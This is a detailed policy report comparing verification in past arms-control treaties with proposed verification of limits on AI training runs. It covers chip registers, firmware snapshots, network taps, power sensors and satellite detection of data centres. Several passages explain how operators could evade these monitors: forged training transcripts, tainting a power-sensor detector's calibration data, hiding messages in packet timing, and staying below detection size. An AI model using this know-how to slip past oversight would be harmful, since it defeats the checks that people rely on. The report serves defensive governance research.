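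The chemical treaty's method is hard to apply to biological weapons because microbes multiply. A plant needs tonnes of ingredients to make tonnes of nerve agent, but a laboratory can grow a military stock from a single vial using equipment that also makes vaccines. Negotiators therefore had no equivalent of the chemical treaty's 200-tonne threshold, because even a small quantity could be dangerous and a large fermenter could have a peaceful use.

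They tried to add verification anyway. From 1995 they worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept occasional visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that the protocol would not help catch cheats, because so many ordinary sites could host forbidden work, and that visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. American officials also worried about the protocol's effect on export controls. The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

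Mahley's first two objections were the detection problem and the disclosure problem almost word for word. These objections alone did not decide the outcome, since European governments also had drug companies and military laboratories to protect and were still willing to keep negotiating from the same text. The Americans were perhaps right that the protocol would have caught few determined cheats, but chemical industry inspections would also fail by that standard.

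Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group also decides by consensus and has faced objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. By the end of the group's August meeting, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

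That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until delegates accept the whole report, and in August the chairman set aside some of the hardest disputes, including the role of consensus in whatever the group creates. More importantly, the paragraphs on verification set out what further discussions might cover. The two new bodies in the draft would review scientific developments and help states cooperate on peaceful biology, but neither would carry out inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process could implode.

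### Tanks and aircraft: counting what is too big to hide

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, dealt with weapons from many factories by counting the finished weapons instead of monitoring the factories. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

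Negotiators defined these weapons so that an inspector could recognise one on sight or with simple measurements. A tank, for instance, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres in a fully rotating turret. Artillery had to have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. The limits did not cover rifles, lorries or mortars smaller than 100 millimetres.

Every year each state told the others how many of these weapons it had and where, unit by unit. Inspectors then chose sites and counted the weapons there. After the initial reductions, a state had to accept inspections each year equal to 15% of its declared units and depots, so each could expect a visit about every seven years on average, far more often than a chemical plant. States could also ask to search areas where nobody had declared any weapons, but the host could refuse.

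The size of the weapons the treaty limited also helped protect secrets. Inspectors had no right to open containers or go through doorways less than two metres wide, because none of these weapons would fit. A base commander could therefore keep codes, radios and documents behind an ordinary door. Some vehicles were harder to classify, such as an armoured ambulance with the same body as a troop carrier. The treaty listed these models and let inspectors look inside them.

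By the end of 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, but they had argued about the count from the beginning. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then assigned three army divisions to its navy and claimed their equipment was exempt. Western governments noticed both moves and by June 1991 had Soviet promises to address them. Because tanks are hard to move or relabel in secret, the two sides could agree on most of the facts even while they argued about the rules.

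Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs. The dispute was over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova and the enlargement of NATO, not a failure to count tanks. Applying the method to small drones would be much harder, since a soldier can carry one indoors and a lorry can hold hundreds.

### Landmines: a cheap weapon and a ban on having it

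Anti-personnel mines can cost as little as three dollars each, and dozens of countries have made them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer them. A member has four years to destroy its stockpile, apart from a small number for training, and ten years to clear its minefields, though other members can extend the clearance deadline. Each year it reports its remaining stocks, what it has destroyed and where its mined areas are.

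The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate and no routine visits. Members can send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect, but they have preferred to ask its government questions. Much of the checking comes from deminers, journalists and the *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaign groups. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, often in front of invited witnesses, but nobody independently confirms that a government reported its whole stock. Ukraine and Greece missed their destruction deadlines by years, and the other members knew because the two governments reported it.

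A complete ban makes this loose system easier to run than a limit would. Any new mine that a member lays is a breach, whereas inspectors under the conventional forces treaty had to know how many tanks a country had before they could tell whether one more broke the limit. Mines also stay in the ground, where they injure people and where experts can identify the model. In 2013, for example, after outside groups and reporters had documented the casualties, Yemen admitted that forces there had laid mines near the capital two years earlier. But a government that kept a secret reserve of mines and never used it would probably escape notice.

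One of the treaty's definitions raises a problem similar to that of autonomous weapons. The treaty bans mines that a victim sets off but permits those that a soldier fires by remote control. The American Claymore mine is therefore legal with a hand-held trigger but banned with a tripwire. An inspector who finds one in a depot can't tell how an army will use it, so members rely on one another's assurances and on evidence from the field.

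Five countries bordering Russia have left the landmine ban since 2025: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while at war. The treaty has no provision for this, and several members objected.

These countries followed the rules for leaving and gave six months' notice, and none left because it had caught another member cheating or been caught itself. The withdrawals matter for verification because destroying a cheap weapon gives little lasting protection. Finland destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, and replacing them would be far quicker and cheaper than rebuilding a tank force. A verifier who sees a stockpile destroyed knows only that its owner would have to rebuild it, which may take months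 if the goods are simple.

### What inspectors could hold on to

The chemical and conventional forces treaties show that verification does not always require production to be limited to a handful of producers, but it does require some way to reduce the number of objects worth checking. Tonnage thresholds do this for chemicals, and they are reasonable because armies need large amounts. They offer less protection against small groups. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a few kilograms of sarin. A compute threshold depends on the same assumption, that anything below it can't do much harm.

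Verification is also easier when few facilities make a chemical. The OPCW can visit Schedule 1 facilities every few years because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make those chemicals. Chlorine is so common that it is on no schedule, and Syrian forces used it repeatedly. The only workable rule for chlorine was the ban on using it as a weapon, which investigators enforced with victims' accounts, munition fragments and samples.

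Checking ordinary computers is more like checking biology laboratories than checking tanks, although a size threshold could still exempt most computers if dangerous work needed thousands of them together. Drone attacks leave wreckage and witnesses, but whereas residue can show that a nerve agent was used, no similar trace shows whether a person chose a drone's target.

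## How verification of AI data centres would work

Researchers have designed ways to check that data centres comply with a limit on large training runs, using methods from older treaties: a register of equipment, declared sites, records kept by the operator and inspections of a sample. No state runs such a system yet. Later designs still use many of the steps from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

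### Registering the chips

The verifier first needs a list of chips. In Shavit's scheme, monitors would count AI chips as they leave the factory and follow them through packaging and assembly to the buyer. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Packaging happens at more sites, so the company that last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. A shared directory would link each chip's serial number to its owner, and owners would report every sale and broken chip.

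Owners install the chips in buildings they have declared, and inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. An operator that does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre can send the chosen servers to a neutral site instead. Inspectors check the serial numbers to see whether the owner still has the chips or has secretly sold them. They also read each chip's log and look for tampering. They have to do this in person because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in security, though doing so usually leaves physical damage.

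### Logging the work and rerunning part of it

During training, a model's weights are split across the memory of many chips. Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, should pause the chip at random moments and copy its part of the weights to the operator's own storage. If the operator could predict these moments, it could load harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware also records a hash, a short string calculated from the copy. The verifier sees only the hash. The operator can't substitute another file later, because that file would give a different hash.

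A fragment of a model does not reveal how someone trained the model, so the operator also keeps a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model from different points in the run). When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. The verifier can use the transcript to work out how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

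An operator could invent a transcript, so the verifier reruns part of the training. Rerunning all of it would take as much computing power as the original run. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first of each pair, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the second. Tiny differences between chips add up, so the two never match exactly and the test allows a small gap. The work takes place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The verifier learns whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules, but does not see the data or the weights.

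Forged transcripts are the weakest point. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the rerunning test, which was designed to settle who owned a model. A state hiding a forbidden run would be a more capable forger, because it would know the run's true history and might spend more on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests making operators commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot know what the snapshots will contain. It is not obvious how to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own data as it learns by trial and error.

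AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator had agreed to have monitored.

### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends on how large the forbidden run is. If a share q of an owner's chips hold evidence of it, the chance that s random inspections all miss is (1 − q)^s. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need

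s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

An owner with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need roughly 3,800 of them for a 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one, so the share of all the owner's chips holding a snapshot from the run, q, is about 3.6%. Inspectors would then have to examine about 63 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. For the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine about 2,000 a month. These figures apply only to the part of a run after it passes the limit, because an earlier snapshot would not show that the limit had been passed.

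Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of the larger size anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Those chips would equal 30 million H100s, only 50% more than the world had at the end of 2025, so the estimate is probably already too low. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, and even several times Shavit's number would be a modest force for a global treaty.

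### Monitoring from outside the chip

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware inside the chip, which a state may not trust if a rival's company made it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as one of six largely independent "layers" of verification. Its plan covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

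| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | One side may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
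| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepted communications | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer simple monitoring devices outside the chip to new features inside it. An AI chip is among the most complicated objects that people make, and nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. A device with one narrow job doesn't need the latest technology, so the two sides could make it together in an older factory, perhaps after only a few months of focused work. New chip features would take years to spread.

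These devices would produce cryptographic commitments, which work like the hashes in Shavit's scheme. The other main part of the plan is a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together. The operator would send the real data there encrypted, and the centre's computers would confirm that it matches the earlier commitments. The verifier could supply its own secret tests, and only the results would leave the centre.

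*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world, hash everything that passes, and send the verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without using a computer, would give the operator a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was getting out. The device would also rewrite spare fields in the data packets and even out their timing, because either could carry a hidden message. Later, the verifier could pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

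Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding one. But a smuggled model could be a far smaller share of the traffic. A one-terabyte model would cross a typical 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds, about 0.003% of a month's traffic if the link is always busy. The same 3,200 checks would have only about a 9% chance of finding it, unless something else drew attention to that transfer. The device is also meant only to stop the results of a forbidden job from leaving, so an operator could still train a model secretly and keep it in the building.

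Sensors on a chip's power supply could detect whether the chip is doing undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program to recognise permitted work and flag anything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run would presumably set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones. However, the test covered only one chip running a very small model.

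Kimpson also found a way for the method to fail without anyone noticing. The program learns from recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chip, and the operator can run training while the verifier is recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely. Testing the program on known training did not expose this, because it still caught more than 99% of training that ran openly. Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusted its tricks to the detector.

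### What exists today

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Some of the chip hardware also exists already. Certain leading AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets a chip prove what it ran without revealing the data. But in April 2026 Ansari, citing an earlier paper, reported that this did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, which include every large training run. According to the same paper, Nvidia had suggested adding the feature in its next generation.

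Cankaya and colleagues' device is still only a design, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The international chip register and the neutral data centre are also only proposals. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done, including on forged transcripts.

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that developers will be able to train big models across many small data centres, so their forecast does not depend on large sites. They rate verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons much lower, as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after the same effort.

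### A draft agreement and its 16-chip line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has turned these ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs worldwide. Only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared, monitored buildings.

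The 16-chip line is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. Real training runs use only part of that. At 40% use, 16 chips together perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

At this speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 158 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, which cuts the time to two years. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the draft's three limits.

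| Compute used | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% use | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The 16-chip line therefore protects the highest limit much better than the middle one. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could download a powerful open-weight model and do a forbidden amount of further training in a few months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that undeclared chips could reach the lowest limit, but they do not mention the middle one when they argue for the line. The draft also forbids owners from linking small clusters together, which matters because training can be spread over several sites.

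A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals owned that many. Even clusters of that size would already be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might still have to fall to eight H100s.

The draft would give governments 120 days to locate and register every larger cluster, and they would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for each training run above 10^22 FLOP. If monitors could not tell what a data centre's chips were doing, the chips would have to be switched off. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if monitors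 could not track its output.

These terms are severe. The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Without that ban, Scher and colleagues estimate that the limits would have to fall by about two-thirds every year to keep models below the same level of ability. They acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement yet.

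### Which steps depend on concentration

Koopmanschap and Barten took their three problems from the division of work in this draft. Only one of them, keeping new chips under monitoring, depends directly on having few manufacturers. As a last resort, governments could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. If a violation needed fewer chips, stealing them in transit would become a more useful way to cheat. Simpler factories might also be enough, though they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

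Monitored chips can be checked one at a time. A log or sensor on a chip works as well under a low limit as under a high one, and inspectors can always cut the power to the building if other methods fail. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that checking monitored chips still works as the limit falls, but becomes more expensive.

Verification could be expensive. By Shavit's figures, catching a training run about 30 times smaller takes about 30 times as many inspections. A network device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose covers the connections out of a whole data centre, so a thousand small sites might need a thousand sets of devices, each with guards or cameras to make sure that no other cable leaves the building. These checks could work with many chip makers and developers, but only if the chips are in a manageable number of buildings.

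If monitors tracked every new chip, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began. If that search failed, the verifier would monitor only the chips that owners chose to disclose.

None of these steps works well for ordinary computers. Shavit left them out partly because checking them would mean policing how people use their own machines, which he considered unacceptable. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement might, depending on its aims, have to require that those cards be monitored too or that manufacturers limit their AI performance.

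### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but do not cap them. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips are used. These could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do national-security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the data and reanalyse it later with better AI.

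This can lead to a vicious circle. A state that fears spying will restrict what it shares. Its rival then becomes less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the deal use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Engineers can't settle how much certainty is enough, because that is a political judgement. In 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

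The best reply is to design checks that release only the compliance result. Shavit's trusted cluster, Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre and Cankaya and colleagues' network device are all meant to do this. Daley recommends this approach, which he calls "filterability", and adds that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the verifier collected and kept. With such a filter, a more accurate sensor need not reveal more secrets, because its readings stay inside the sealed facility. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means the verifier could detect more cheating without learning more about anything else.

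This answers much of the objection only if the sealed facility can resist a rival's best hackers. Daley says it is conjecture that filtering would work against a nation-state. A filter also cannot hide what a rival learns from satellites, job advertisements or electricity use.

When a check fails or gives an unclear result, the verifier will want to know why, and the accused state will have to choose between revealing more and looking guilty. Harack and colleagues leave open whether people would need access in such cases. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites and rely more on automated checks there. That protects secrets but puts fewer inspectors where a government could most easily hide a project.

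Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to match the main parts of the designs above, with inspectors providing oversight, rerun training providing proof, and network devices and neutral data centres forming the infrastructure. The paper suggests that researchers from the two countries can at least agree on what the options are, but it does not commit either government. Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

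## How many AI chips and data centres can be found

A register of AI chips would have to start with the millions that companies have already sold, and no complete public list of those exists. The best substitute is Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where the large data centres are. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used these figures to judge how well a search for hidden chips would work. They reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company and had identified facilities holding 15% of the total.

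The figure of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, which is measured in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. One of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so inspectors reading serial numbers would be looking for a different number of chips.

### Counting chips from sales figures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The researchers estimate each company's output from revenue, average prices and any sales figures they can find. Most of their 90% confidence intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. They trust their Nvidia figures most and their Amazon figures least. They leave out smaller designers and do not subtract chips that have broken or gone out of use.

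Dividing the chips among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership. Financial analysts estimate how much each customer buys, and Epoch AI compares those estimates with some of the companies' total investment. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. Epoch AI raised that share to about 13% for 2025, because keeping it the same would have meant that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI spending boom. This method is sensible for studying a market, but a chip "traced" this way has only been assigned to a company by calculation, without anyone following it to a building.

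That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a single group, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, and that around a million would remain unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

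The limit is less certain than it looks. A 5% error in the worldwide total would also come to a million, and Epoch AI's error could easily be larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, so some chips may be counted in the wrong category.

The total is also almost a year old. In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the stock would roughly triple again during the year, to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, and that the other 4 million to 8 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Chips in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat, so a search for working data centres would miss them.

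An inspectorate with access to the chip makers' order books would do far better than researchers who have to rely on public statements.

### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI has found many more data centres since the count that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Its September 2026 update covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to the database's *Methodology*. In late November the database held 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimates can together draw 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

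Coverage roughly tripled largely because Epoch AI searched more, so the earlier 15% understated how many data centres a determined search could find. The remaining 54% may not be hidden either, because Epoch AI prioritises large sites, mostly covers the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also says the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

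The search usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a planning document. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those of an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling units with large fans stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A nearby substation connects it to the grid.

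The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of how much power the computers use:

computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, floor area, and the number and width of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The capacity listed in a permit for the building was almost exactly the same.

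Some estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of it. However, the researchers had used the same comparisons to adjust the model, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. They judge that, more broadly, 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. The researchers once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of its size, because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

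The same methods work in China, at least for a site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The fans on the cooling towers looked blurred, which showed that the fans were turning, and cars parked outside one building suggested that staff had moved in. Epoch AI estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of power for its computers and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the compute at the largest American site. But construction had begun with an official ceremony, and the estimate relied partly on public reports of how full the buildings were. Finding an unknown site would be harder than monitoring a known one like this.

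Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it unlikely that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from others. But Epoch AI sometimes does so by the amount of cooling, and it left one zone at Horinger out of its AI estimate on that basis. Infrared images can add evidence that a data centre is in use, because a building in use may stay at about the same temperature all day.

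Electricity records offer a second, independent check. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A flat load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to investigate a building, but the verifier would still need a photograph or a visit to find out what was inside. Utilities also have to hand over the records. Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

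### Why small sites disappear

The estimate that satellites can reliably find only data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes largely from one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that detects data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

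Four sites is a small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

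A national search would also depend on how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If it examined a million buildings and was wrong about one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to check.

A better reason to expect trouble finding data centres below 10 megawatts is that small ones use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for American commercial buildings with estimates of the number of data centres worldwide from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023).

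| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings over 18,500 square metres and 3% of smaller ones | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | No separate estimate |
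| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so 3% of them is on the order of 100,000 and 43% is well over a million. A facility of the smallest size fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like that of a shop or an office. Its electricity use doesn't stand out either, because millions of American businesses use a similar amount.

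The percentages don't separate the top two rows as clearly, because 3% appears in both. A 10-megawatt site stands out because its equipment is large relative to the building. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a row of tall cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building. The air-cooled chillers at a 1-megawatt site would look normal on a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

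The amount of compute that fits under the limit also depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the computers at the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, use 824 megawatts of electricity for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 kilowatts each. Huawei's chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt site could hold around 12,000 H100-equivalents with the Abilene equipment but about 4,800 with Huawei's. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit into a building that satellites may overlook.

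### Which training runs would show

A limit on training is a number of operations, and the detection line is a number of megawatts. To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on H100s that achieve 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Each chip then performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 such chips. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, they draw about 3 megawatts, so satellites might well miss the site. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips and 32 megawatts, which is well above the detection threshold.

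| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Compared with the 10-megawatt line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Far below |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Below |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Above |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Far above |

Published proposals for an AI treaty differ in whether satellites alone could enforce their limits on training. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size would need a site that any competent analyst with commercial satellite images should notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10^25, and Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24. Satellites alone could not enforce either of these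 lower limits, which depend on registering chips before they reach small sites. If a dangerous model came to need less compute, the other proposals would also have to move towards lower limits and chip registration.

The result for 10^26 FLOP is less certain than it looks in the table. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips, to about 16,000. If they were also as efficient as the equipment at Abilene, the run would need only about 13 megawatts, barely above the threshold. The result also assumes a 90-day run, and a longer run would need fewer chips. Ten thousand H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under ten months. A verifier therefore has to decide how long a violation might last before deciding how small a site it needs to find.

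Sales estimates are too imprecise to show that the 32,000 H100s in the example are missing. Those chips account for about 0.16% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the uncertainty intervals on Epoch AI's estimates are hundreds of times wider than that. Only a register of individual chips could reveal a loss that small.

### What intelligence agencies might see

All these figures come from public records and images that anyone can buy. Intelligence agencies can combine these with informers, intercepted communications and their own satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little idea of how small a data centre an agency could find. An open study that proves outsiders can detect a 10-megawatt site doesn't rule out an agency detecting a 1-megawatt site.

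The open results are a fair minimum for what any agency could find when data centres are built openly. They may not be for a secret military project, because Epoch AI finds many of its sites through announcements and permits, which such a project might not produce. Deliberate concealment would make every method less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

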